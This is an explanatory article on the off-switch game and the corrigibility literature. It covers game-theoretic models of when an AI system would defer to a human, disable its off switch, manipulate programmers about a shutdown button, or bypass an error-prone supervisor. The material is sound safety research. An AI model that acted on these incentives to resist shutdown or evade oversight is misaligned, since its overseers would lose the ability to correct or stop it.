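# The Off-Switch Game: the 2016 Berkeley paper on why an uncertain machine would let itself be switched off

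## Why did Berkeley's new AI safety centre write a paper about an off switch?

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of whether a robot that could disable its own off switch has any reason to leave it working. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, devised it with his advisers there, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. In the model, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) showed that a robot which serves the human's preferences, but is unsure what they are, does best by waiting, provided the human chooses well enough. The paper belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

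### The quarrel over self-preservation

The idea of controlling a machine through its power supply is at least as old as Alan Turing's 1951 radio lecture, in which he spoke of "turning off the power at strategic moments". By 2015 AI researchers disagreed about whether a very capable machine would let anyone switch it off. Some held that a machine has no reason to resist unless its builders program a drive for self-preservation into it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace this view to a 2015 Tech Insider article about an AI researcher at Facebook. If this view is right, builders can prevent resistance by leaving that drive out.

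Stephen Omohundro had argued the opposite in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives". He described self-preservation as an instrumental goal, a subgoal that helps with almost any other. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, so that staying switched on has no value in itself. If someone switches it off on the way, no coffee arrives, or as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A plan that keeps people away from the switch therefore scores better than one that doesn't, as long as the precaution takes little effort, even if no one has built in a fear of death.

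The argument applies only to a machine that plans ahead, has a model of the world that includes the switch, and has some way to interfere with the switch. A coffee machine meets none of these conditions, and engineers can easily make simple programs stop on command, so the two camps were partly talking about different machines. Russell (2017), in slides for a conference talk, listed "we can just switch it off" among the sceptics' standard replies and answered that a superintelligent entity would be very unlikely to overlook that possibility.

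### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (2015) gave the worry a technical form. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it. At a minimum, it must tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive them, tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve their ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

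They simplified this to a toy case called the shutdown problem. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The task is to write a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, under which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does nothing to prevent or cause a press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal work.

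The obvious approach is to score the work normally if nobody presses the button, and to award a fixed number of points for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that this goes wrong if the award is too low or too high. Suppose the work is worth 10 points, shutting down on command is worth c, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. The agent can give up 1 point of work to dissuade them, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%. Leaving them alone earns an expected 5 + 0.5c points and manipulating them earns 8.1 + 0.1c, so manipulation wins whenever c is below 7.75. If the agent can instead give up that point to provoke a press, raising the chance to 90%, it gains by doing so whenever c is above 10.25. The less work the agent has to give up to manipulate them, the closer c has to be to 10.

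Utility indifference, a technique of Armstrong's, tries to hold the balance at that point automatically. Write U_N for the normal score and U_S for the score that rewards shutdown. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if somebody does, where the correction f depends on the agent's first action:

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

E is the expected value, or probability-weighted average. The first term credits the agent with the value of all the work it would have done, and the second cancels whatever it expected to get from shutting down. Both branches are then worth the same, so the agent will not give up any U_N to make a press more or less likely.

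That solves the problem of the badly chosen award but creates two others. First, the agent has no reason to keep its own shutdown behaviour in working order. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery halt on command takes any effort, the agent will not do it, because f compensates for whatever it would lose in the shutdown branch. Second, the agent chooses as if nobody will ever press the button, which gives it a reason to arrange presses that coincide with bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the agent counts only the futures in which the button is not pressed, and in those the coin came up heads.

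Soares and colleagues thought a different way of computing the expectations might repair the second flaw. They were less hopeful about the first, because the method works by compensating the agent. Even with a perfect way of combining the two scores, someone would still have to write U_S and decide, for example, whether an agent halfway through a construction job should freeze its cranes at once or make the site safe first. Soares and colleagues called the problem "wide-open".

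They had also briefly considered the idea that Berkeley would take up, that uncertainty about its own utility function might make an agent open to correction. They argued that such an agent would still resist correction of the rule it uses to resolve the uncertainty. Their example is a machine built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to steer it by telling it when they are unhappy. The machine would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. MIRI researchers later raised a version of this objection to the Berkeley result.

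### A goal that only the human knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead traced the difficulty to how the shutdown problem represents the person at the button. As they read it, the person presses the button with some fixed probability, whether or not the agent's plan is good. Waiting to see whether the button is pressed is then worth a weighted average of acting and being off, which can never exceed the better of the two. At best, waiting ties with the better option, which is why indifference looked like the only solution. But if the person presses the button *because* the plan is bad, the press carries information that the agent can use.

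For this they needed a model in which the machine has something to learn about its own goal, and they already had one in the assistance game. In an assistance game, a human and a machine both pursue the human's goal, but only the human knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what the human does. The same four researchers had set out the basic form in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016), usually shortened to CIRL. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's goals from their behaviour. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Hadfield-Menell illustrated the difference with a robot that watches a person get up, wash their face and fetch a coffee. If the robot infers the person's goals and naively adopts them as its own, it will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A robot that plays the assistance game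 well will have the coffee ready the next day while the person is still washing.

In CIRL, the person may also know that the robot is watching and choose actions that show it what they want. The off-switch game reduces this to one round, one proposed action and one human move, which is the robot's only evidence about what the human wants.

### From a talk in June 2016 to IJCAI

The idea predates the centre, which helped to fund the paper. Hadfield-Menell presented it on 8 June 2016 at MIRI's Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI), a programme of talks and workshops that MIRI ran with the Future of Humanity Institute from 27 May to 17 June. Russell had spoken on the opening day about reorienting AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", and had promised to address the arguments of those who saw no need for it.

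The slides for Hadfield-Menell's June talk, *The Off Switch*, attribute the opposing case to "Sarah the (fictional) skeptical AI researcher", who sees no existential risk because people can turn off any system that becomes a problem. The talk's abstract acknowledged that corrigibility alone is easy, because a machine that turns itself off at once is perfectly corrigible, though useless "except perhaps as a novelty item". It is harder to build a machine that is corrigible and also does its job. A designer who fixes the reward in advance commits the robot to a preference for being on or for being off, but she installs a switch because she does not know which she will want. The slides discuss three remedies. Hard-coding a penalty for the robot switching itself off requires the designer to draw up a blacklist of bad actions. Making the robot certain that shutdown will come exactly when it should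 means giving it a false belief, unless the belief is true, in which case there is no need for a switch. Making the robot indifferent to shutdown gives it no reason to preserve its makers' ability to shut it down.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), or CHAI, announced its launch on 29 August, with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Russell would lead it. The co-investigators and collaborators included Abbeel, Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, and four computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field, and considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic that it knew of. Russell told Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, that his group's work had begun to produce "surprising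 new ideas" about the form a safe AI system could take. The off switch was presumably one of these ideas, since the June talk had taken place less than three months earlier.

According to its arXiv listing, the four posted the paper on 24 November 2016 and last revised it on 16 June 2017. In between, they took it to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) workshop on AI, ethics and society, held in San Francisco on 4 February 2017. The 2017 version of *The Off-Switch Game* takes up eight pages of the main-track proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which met in Melbourne that August. The acknowledgements list CHAI and the Open Philanthropy Project first among the funders, followed by the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, the Future of Life Institute and the US National Science Foundation.

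### What the sceptics made of it

Hadfield-Menell gave Filan two reasons for writing the paper. The group wanted to translate some of the ideas in *Corrigibility* into an assistance game. Also, when Russell spoke to AI researchers about existential risk, he kept hearing that one can always turn the system off. The group thought a system's incentive to resist being turned off was "a relatively clear observation", easy to state in English and not hard to prove, and wanted to write it down in a form that nobody could miss.

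Hadfield-Menell said the argument had "not really" persuaded anyone. He said opponents moved on to other concerns before it was settled, and that many of them had been anxious to protect research funding from another collapse like the one that followed the hype of the 1980s. Russell's slides likewise list "it might be bad for funding" among the reasons people gave for not mentioning risks. This is one side's account of the other side's motives, and it doesn't answer their arguments. Hadfield-Menell did refer listeners to a post by a critic, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, for a better-thought-out reply. The post is "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI", according to the show notes from AXRP (2021), Filan's podcast.

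Brooks (2017) wrote a couple of weeks after the Melbourne conference. He names neither the paper nor its authors, and criticises the wider worry about machines with misaligned values, above all the thought experiment of a machine that converts everything within reach into paper clips. He argues that no such program could exist, because a machine clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal that humans gave it would have to understand the trouble it was causing them. He also thinks it a "vain hope" to prove mathematically that an AI system's goals match ours, when large teams working for years cannot prove a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. He adds that people lived alongside horses for thousands of years without a single theorem about them. He also argues that merely annoying machines would come before dangerous ones, and that people would adapt.

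The argument from understanding bears most directly on the off switch, but it confuses knowing what people want with acting on it. A reader made this point under the post. Brooks replied that a machine able to trick people must understand what they want and need. The reader agreed, but said the machine still has no impetus to care. Soares and colleagues made much the same point in 2015: an agent that discovers its programmers meant to give it a different goal has, by default, a reason to stop them from making the change, because the change scores badly by its current goal. The Berkeley model assumes that the robot has a reason to act on what people want. The robot's objective is the human's utility, so what it learns about people's wishes changes what it does.

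Brooks's objection about proof is stronger, at least against the phrase "provably beneficial". "The Off-Switch Game" proves theorems about incentives in a model it compares to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it doesn't verify any actual software. In 2021 Hadfield-Menell called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said that building a present-day system as the solution to one would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because methods for tracking uncertainty about goals were not good enough. The gradual arrival of advanced AI would affect how much warning people get, but not a machine's incentive to avoid being switched off. Brooks's view of how far away such machines were has also aged badly. In 2017 he could still write that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first course.

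Russell later made uncertainty about goals central to a programme for the whole field. Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* sums up the proposal in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) as programming computers to work out our goals from our behaviour instead of building those goals in. A machine that learns people's goals could be useful without being controllable, and the off-switch result connects usefulness to control. Russell's later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls the usual approach, in which designers specify an objective and the machine optimises it, unworkable as a basis for further progress, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes instead a machine that is uncertain about the true objective and therefore more "deferential to humans". The off-switch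 game is the simplest case in which that deference follows from the machine's own objective, without a separate rule requiring obedience.

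## Why would a robot that is unsure what people want leave its off switch alone?

The off-switch game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and concerns a single action, a, that R could take. The number U_a is what the action would be worth to H. H knows this number. R wants H's payoff to be as high as possible, but has only a probability distribution over U_a. R moves first and has three options:

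- Act at once, by disabling the switch or getting round H in some other way. H receives U_a.
- Switch itself off. H receives 0.
- Defer, written w(a): tell H that it would like to do a, and wait. H then either allows the action and receives U_a, or switches R off and receives 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching R off at 0 for convenience, since only the difference in value between the two outcomes affects anyone's choice. A positive U_a means that H is better off if R takes the action than if R is switched off.

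R decides whether H gets to use the switch. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) that the model is meant to show when a system has an incentive to bypass oversight, so bypassing has to be one of its options. R's first move represents anything a capable machine might do to keep people away from the switch.

H's behaviour enters as a function π, where π(U_a) is the probability that she lets the action proceed when it is worth U_a to her. Deferring is therefore worth E[π(U_a)·U_a] on average. R's best alternative is either acting or switching itself off, whichever looks better in advance, and it is worth max{E[U_a], 0}. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the difference:

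Δ = E[π(U_a)·U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

The same quantity is the smaller of two margins:

Δ = min{ E[−U_a·(1 − π(U_a))], E[U_a·π(U_a)] }

The robot strictly prefers to defer to the human only if it expects deferring to be better than both acting immediately and switching itself off. Deferring differs from acting only when the human stops the robot, which is a gain if the action would have been harmful and a loss if it would have been good. Deferring differs from switching itself off only when the human lets the robot go ahead.

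### When the human never errs

Theorem 1 assumes that H is rational: she allows the action if U_a is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. π is then always 1 or 0, and the margins become:

over acting: E[−U_a | U_a < 0] · Pr(U_a < 0)

over switching off: E[U_a | U_a > 0] · Pr(U_a > 0)

Deferring beats acting by the average harm of a bad action multiplied by the chance that the action is bad. It beats switching off by the average benefit of a good action multiplied by the chance that the action is good. Neither margin can be negative, so Δ is never negative. If R gives some probability to both possibilities, both margins are positive and deferring is better than either alternative. Deferring ties with acting if R is sure that the action cannot do harm, and with switching off if R is sure that it cannot do good.

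Russell's example in *Human Compatible* is a digital assistant deciding whether to book its owner into an expensive hotel. Neth (2025) works through the numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The assistant's estimate of the booking's value to her ranges from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10, the midpoint. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because she turns down the other 40% of bookings, which would have been worth −20 to her on average.

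Neth then makes the assistant more confident, with a range from −10 to 90. Booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, but Δ has fallen from 8 to 0.5 because a bad booking is now less likely and less harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave R a bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief. Δ rises with the spread of the belief, falls as its average moves away from zero in either direction, and approaches zero as the spread does.

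"The Off-Switch Game" calls the reasoning "exactly analogous" to a standard result about the value of information. As Neth presents it, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free information before choosing. Whatever they learn, they can still take the action they would have taken anyway, and sometimes the evidence will point them to a better one. In the game, R learns from H's decision whether U_a is positive or negative. Unlike Good's learner, R leaves the final choice to H, but this changes nothing if H is rational, because she chooses what R would have chosen had it known.

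Good's theorem also assumes that there is no penalty for learning, and the game has no penalty for waiting. If 1 point were subtracted for the attention the owner needs to answer the assistant's message, asking would still gain 7 points in the first hotel case but would lose half a point in the second.

### Why the human has to press for a reason

Suppose instead that H allows the action with a fixed probability q, regardless of U_a. Deferring is then worth q·E[U_a]. With the first hotel belief and q = 1/2, deferring is worth 5, while booking outright is worth 10. Making the assistant more uncertain doesn't raise the value of deferring if the average stays at 10, because the formula depends only on the average. Whatever q is, deferring can at most tie with the best alternative.

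This is why AI researchers could so often ignore uncertainty about a machine's objective. Russell explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that when nothing can resolve the uncertainty, the decision problem is equivalent to one with a single, averaged objective. This simplification fails if the machine may receive more evidence about the objective. R gets such evidence from a rational H's decision, but not from a lightning strike that happens to cut its power.

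A robot that treats shutdown as a chance event will either disable the switch or shut itself down. In his June 2016 slides, Hadfield-Menell called such an agent "either useless or dangerous" under almost any reward function.

The paper links this to the indifference result of Soares and colleagues, who could at best make an agent not care whether anyone shut it down. An arXiv version calls their shutdown problem "essentially analogous" to the game with a random human, apart from "superficial differences". In the conference version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim only that the ties in the random case are analogous to the indifference results. The milder wording is fairer because the agent in the shutdown problem can affect how likely someone is to press the button, and much of the difficulty comes from its reasons for doing so, whereas the random version fixes that probability in advance.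 In both models, though, the agent learns nothing about its goal from the press, which is what matters here. Hadfield-Menell described them to Filan as "very similar models of the world" with different assumptions about what the agent believes.

### When the human makes mistakes

Real people's judgement is somewhere between perfect and a coin flip. To see how that affects the theorem, suppose the action is worth −10 with probability p, which is below one half, and +10 otherwise. H misjudges the action with probability e in either case.

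Acting at once is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10(1 − 2p). If R defers, H receives +10 when the action is good and she rightly allows it, and −10 when it is bad and she wrongly allows it. The value of deferring is therefore 10(1 − p)(1 − e) − 10pe, which simplifies to 10(1 − p − e). Subtracting the value of acting gives:

Δ = 10(p − e)

So R defers only if p, the chance it gives that the action is bad, exceeds H's error rate. R never does better by switching itself off than by acting, because p is below one half. If p is 20% and H errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 7 and acting is worth 6. If H errs 30% of the time, deferring is worth 5, so R does better to disable the switch.

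The same threshold determines whether a press would convince R to stop. With p at 20% and e at 10%, a press raises the probability that the action is bad to 69%, and R would agree that it should stop. With e at 30%, a press raises it to only 37%, and R would still prefer to act. Good's theorem still holds for a robot that can hear H's opinion and then overrule her, since it can never expect to lose by listening. But leaving the off switch alone means accepting H's decision even when R would have decided otherwise, and R can expect to lose by doing so if H is error-prone.

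A constant error rate is crude, because people are less likely to get important decisions wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a noisily rational H, who errs mostly when little is at stake:

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β))

The parameter β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows without limit her choices approach a coin flip. If the assistant's owner follows this rule with β = 10, she approves a hotel worth 10 to her 73% of the time and one worth 50 to her more than 99% of the time. With the assistant's first belief, from −40 to 60, asking her is worth about 16.5, which is less than the 18 it was worth when she never erred but more than the 10 for booking outright. With the more confident belief, from −10 to 90, asking is worth about 39.5 and booking outright 40, so the assistant books without asking. Greater confidence can therefore reverse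 the incentive to ask when the owner makes a moderate amount of error, whereas it could only shrink that incentive when she never erred.

Theorem 2 gives the general condition for the case where R's belief about U_a is Gaussian, with average μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of H's response, or how much more likely she is to allow the action when it becomes slightly more valuable, and E[π′] is the average of that slope over R's belief. C is the event that H overrides R's best guess. If μ is positive, R's best guess is that it should act, and H overrides it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, R's best guess is that it should switch itself off, and H overrides it by letting the action go ahead.

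The second term, |μ|·Pr(C), is what R would expect to lose by deferring if H's overrides were unrelated to the action's value. The first term is what R gains because they are related. It grows with R's uncertainty and with how closely H's decisions follow the action's value. With μ = 10 and σ = 20, if H is perfectly rational, the first term is about 7 and the second about 3, so Δ is about 4. If H flips a coin instead, the first term is 0 and the second is 5, so Δ is −5. If μ is exactly 0, the second term is 0, so deferring is optimal however noisily rational H is.

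When U_a has a Gaussian distribution, E[U_a·π(U_a)] equals μ·E[π] + σ²·E[π′]. Subtracting the value of the best alternative, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise, gives the two terms in the formula above.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool as an example of when a robot should not defer to a human. They write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child "a big red off switch". The car is nearly certain that it should drive safely to school, so σ is small. The toddler could not tell a real fault from a normal journey, so β is large. Δ is therefore negative, and the car should keep control. They add that the argument depends on limited reasoning capacity and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

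Even a capable adult may judge badly when not paying attention. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a self-driving car should sometimes act without waiting for its passenger's decision, because someone who has to turn back to the road and work out what is going on may do worse than the car's best guess. H's error rate therefore depends on the situation as well as the person, and the same passenger might judge very well whether to set out.

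### A robot with no doubts

Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of U_a, rightly or wrongly. Call the value u. The two margins are then −u(1 − π(u)) over acting and u·π(u) over switching off, and Δ is the smaller:

if u > 0: Δ = −u(1 − π(u))

if u < 0: Δ = u·π(u)

A robot that is certain how much an action is worth can't gain by deferring to H, the human. Deferring is as good as the best alternative if H is sure to choose correctly, and worse if there is any chance that she won't. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10 and believes H has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping it, it expects to lose 0.1 by deferring. This gives it a tiny incentive to disable the switch. Any appreciable loss from tampering would outweigh that incentive, but the game leaves such losses out. The incentive grows in proportion to the action's value.

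The arXiv text swaps these two cases, giving −U_a(1 − π) for negative values and U_a·π for positive ones. Both expressions would be zero or positive for any H, so a robot certain of U_a would never do worse by deferring, which contradicts the corollary. A sentence in the proof of Theorem 2 contains the same swap, but the final formula there is correct.

### How much doubt should a designer build in?

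If more uncertainty gives R a stronger incentive to defer, a designer might want to make R as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a designer building R for customers she has not met. She knows from market research how U_a varies across customers, and each customer can give R a noisy indication of what the action is worth to them. The designer can program R to treat that indication as less reliable than it is, which keeps R more uncertain about U_a.

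Δ rises as she does this, but the average value that customers get from R peaks when R's uncertainty matches the evidence, and then falls. The earlier example with p and e shows one reason. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of a bad action at 5%, and H errs 10% of the time. Acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5, but a robot built to believe the chance is 20% will defer. Overconfidence also reduces the value. If the true chance is 20% and R believes it is 5%, R will act, which is worth 6, when deferring would have been worth 7.

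Excess uncertainty loses more value when R has more actions to choose from. H can veto a proposal, but in this game she cannot replace it with a better one, so R has to find a good action itself. A robot with ten possible errands and no idea which one its owner wants will usually propose the wrong one. She can prevent any harm by refusing, but the errand she wanted doesn't get done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that incentives for oversight will be harder to create as an AI system's decisions become more complex.

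They also take their results as evidence that a system that lets people switch it off will probably be less valuable to those people. The results support only a narrower claim, that deference and usefulness conflict once the robot is more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Up to that point, making an overconfident robot more uncertain makes it both more useful and more willing to defer.

Where that point lies depends on what R knows about people's wishes, and whether R defers there depends on how often people err. Hadfield-Menell concluded in his slides that R remains correctable only if its uncertainty grows with human error, but the model doesn't ensure that this happens. If R has good evidence about what people want but they often misjudge when to switch it off, the designer can either build an accurate robot that bypasses them or make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants,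 which makes it less useful.

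## Does the result survive when the human knows less or the robot is not an ideal reasoner?

Theorem 1, which says that R never does worse by deferring to a rational H, assumes that:

- R wants what H wants.
- H knows what the action is worth to her and chooses accordingly.
- R reads her decision correctly.
- R maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.
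- There is only one round, and R can learn about U_a only from H's decision.

Theorem 2 covers a human who makes mistakes, but only when the robot's belief about U_a, the utility of its proposed action, is Gaussian. Later papers relax these assumptions further, and most find that the robot sometimes has a reason to bypass the human.

### Any belief, any pattern of error

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, considered both the Gaussian belief and the noisily rational human unrealistic. They reduce R's choice to five numbers: the probability g that the action is good, its average benefit G if it is good, its average harm B if it is bad, and H's error rate in each case. Suppose she wrongly refuses a good action with probability r and wrongly allows a bad one with probability s. Then:

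acting: g·G − (1 − g)·B

deferring: g·(1 − r)·G − (1 − g)·s·B

Deferring is better than acting if the harm H would rightly prevent outweighs the benefit she would wrongly prevent. The printed theorem has H's chance of judging a bad action correctly where it should have s, but the proof has the right term.

In the hotel case where the booking's value ranges from −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 and asking the owner is worth 18(1 − r) − 8s, where r is the share of good bookings she refuses and s is the share of bad bookings she approves. If she approves every booking, asking is also worth 10, so the assistant loses nothing by asking. If she catches every bad booking but refuses half the good ones, asking is worth 9, so the assistant books without asking. A robot that expects its action to be good therefore has more reason to bypass an overcautious supervisor than to bypass one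 who approves everything.

The five numbers are enough only if H's error rate among good actions, and likewise among bad ones, doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Wängberg and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they present it as covering every belief and every kind of human error. A noisily rational owner makes most of her mistakes about bookings that hardly matter. With β = 10, calculating the value of asking her from the five numbers gives 14.6, but the correct value is 16.5. To get the correct value, R has to weight each possible error by how much would be lost.

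### A robot that knows something the human doesn't

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that H may have information that R lacks, so a robot that knew her preferences exactly could still choose something disastrous. A capable machine may also know things that H doesn't, which the original game leaves out because H always knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) lets each player see only part of the situation. H is still perfectly rational, R still wants what she wants, and they follow the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff.

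In their main example, H wants R to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. R knows whether the code it has written is of a legacy or a modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If R always asks, H can't tell which code it has written. She does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. Now suppose R runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. H then knows that any request concerns modern code, and she refuses on version 1.0. Legacy code is now worth 1 on average and modern code 2.5. The plan as a whole is worth 1.75, so H is better off when R bypasses her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational.

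If R could tell H which code it had written, always asking would be worth 2 and would again be the best plan. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if R can tell H everything it has observed, some optimal plan has R always defer. They also prove that if H can tell R everything she has observed, some optimal plan has R never defer.

Partly improving H's information can make R defer less, the opposite of what a designer would expect. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, H at first sees only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is then for R always to ask, and it is worth 1. When H can see the whole number, the best plan is worth 4/3, but R runs one of its two types of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which R defers less because it knows less, or because it can send H a wider range of messages. In optimal play, extra information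 and extra messages never lower the payoff, even when they reduce deference.

These plans are by definition the best available for H, so it isn't obvious that R's bypassing her is a problem. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. That is a fair worry about real systems, but it falls outside the model, where bypassing H doesn't leave her worse off. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

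### Options that people cannot compare

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that the model of Wängberg and colleagues represents human error as a chance that H wants the worst outcome, and that R never learns her preferences in it. In their own model, H first sends R a list of comparisons. For example, she might prefer a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. From the list, R estimates how much she would like any given amount, and how uncertain that estimate is. R then compares a new recipe with the best one she knows, and can go ahead with the new one, do nothing or let her decide.

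The original results still hold, whether H is rational or makes random errors. If sending a message reduces the payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never asks, even if H is rational.

The new part concerns options that H can't rank. She may be unable to tell two similar risottos apart, or she may judge them by several standards at once, such as taste and price. With several standards, R can rule out an option only if another is better by all of them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if H is rational and R is uncertain, R can't rule out deferring. This is weaker than Theorem 1, because R may not be able to rule out the alternatives either, which would leave it no reason to pick deferring over them. They expect R to be more uncertain about several standards than about one, and so to defer more often, but they don't prove it.

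*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) puts the shutdown problem into the same kind of model by attaching a shutdown instruction to every option, so H's wish to switch R off becomes one more preference that she communicates. The design requires, among other things, that this preference and her preferences about R's ordinary work do not affect each other.

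Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which R received 30 error-prone comparisons. R never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate of H's utility, but it sometimes did with each of three methods that tracked its uncertainty. They conclude that designers should avoid machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. They call the single-estimate method a "neural network", which is misleading because a neural network can also output a range of possibilities with a probability for each.

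### Refusing free information

So far, R has maximised expected utility and trusted its own reasoning. Neth argues that a real AI agent may do neither. I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker expect to do worse would then no longer apply.

Some decision theories, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's, allow an agent to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Neth thinks designers might want this, because many people choose that way themselves. But such an agent may refuse free information for fear that it will mislead. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and H misjudges it a quarter of the time. Deferring then has a 37.5% chance of gaining 10 and a 12.5% chance of losing 10, so an ordinary robot values it at 2.5. A cautious robot might start from the worst outcome, −10, and add each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability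 of doing at least that well:

−10 + 10 × 0.875² + 10 × 0.375² ≈ −0.9

The cautious robot switches itself off because the value of doing so is certain to be 0, which makes it safe but useless. If the result of acting were certain and the result of shutting down were not, the same robot would act without asking. Agents that use ranges of probabilities, because they have too little evidence for exact ones, can also refuse information.

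Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. In many realistic problems, exact updating is too demanding for any computer, and even approximating it is hard in general. An advanced AI agent would also know that it is a physical device that can malfunction. According to Neth, any doubt about whether it will update correctly creates some situation in which an expected-utility maximiser should refuse free information. The guarantee therefore fails, but this result does not show how common such situations are.

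Neither argument works against the original game if H never errs and her decision takes effect automatically. Deferring is then at least as good as either acting or switching off, whatever U_a turns out to be. R can see this without trusting its own updating, and even a cautious R has no reason to refuse to defer. Aversion to information becomes a problem only if H's answer may be wrong or if R makes the final choice itself. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that the argument depends on whether R carries out H's decision automatically.

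### A garbled answer

Neth's other objection applies even to a perfect expected-utility maximiser. Take the hotel case where the value ranges from −10 to 90. The owner wants the hotel with probability 90%, in which case it is worth 45 to her on average. Otherwise it costs her 5 on average. Now suppose that "yes" and "no" are confused with probability ε, whichever she means. Asking is worth:

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

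Booking outright is worth 40, so deferring to her answer is better only if the error rate ε is below 0.5/41, which Neth gives as around 1.2%. He calculates that at an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said. Even after a "no", there would still be a 16% chance that she wanted the hotel, and the gain from a wanted hotel is nine times the loss from an unwanted one.

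The threshold error rate depends heavily on the robot's confidence. It is about 31% with the range from −40 to 60, and about 0.3% with a range from −5 to 95. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will go ahead without asking.

The robot could get a wrong answer because of a bad microphone, or because the owner, H, lies or deceives herself about what she wants. Benavoli and colleagues argue that H has no incentive to lie to a robot that serves her, at least when her judgement isn't subject to random error, but she could still deceive herself. A real assistant could catch most mishearings by asking "are you sure?", which the one-round game doesn't allow. Asking again would help less with self-deception, because she would probably give the same answer.

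Neth considers several replies. A designer might program R to assume that people's answers are always accurate, but Neth doubts that this is feasible and thinks it would severely impair R at tasks that require a realistic view of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. A designer could also avoid building agents that are averse to risk or ambiguity, but Neth considers it a significant drawback if AI agents can't share attitudes that many people have.

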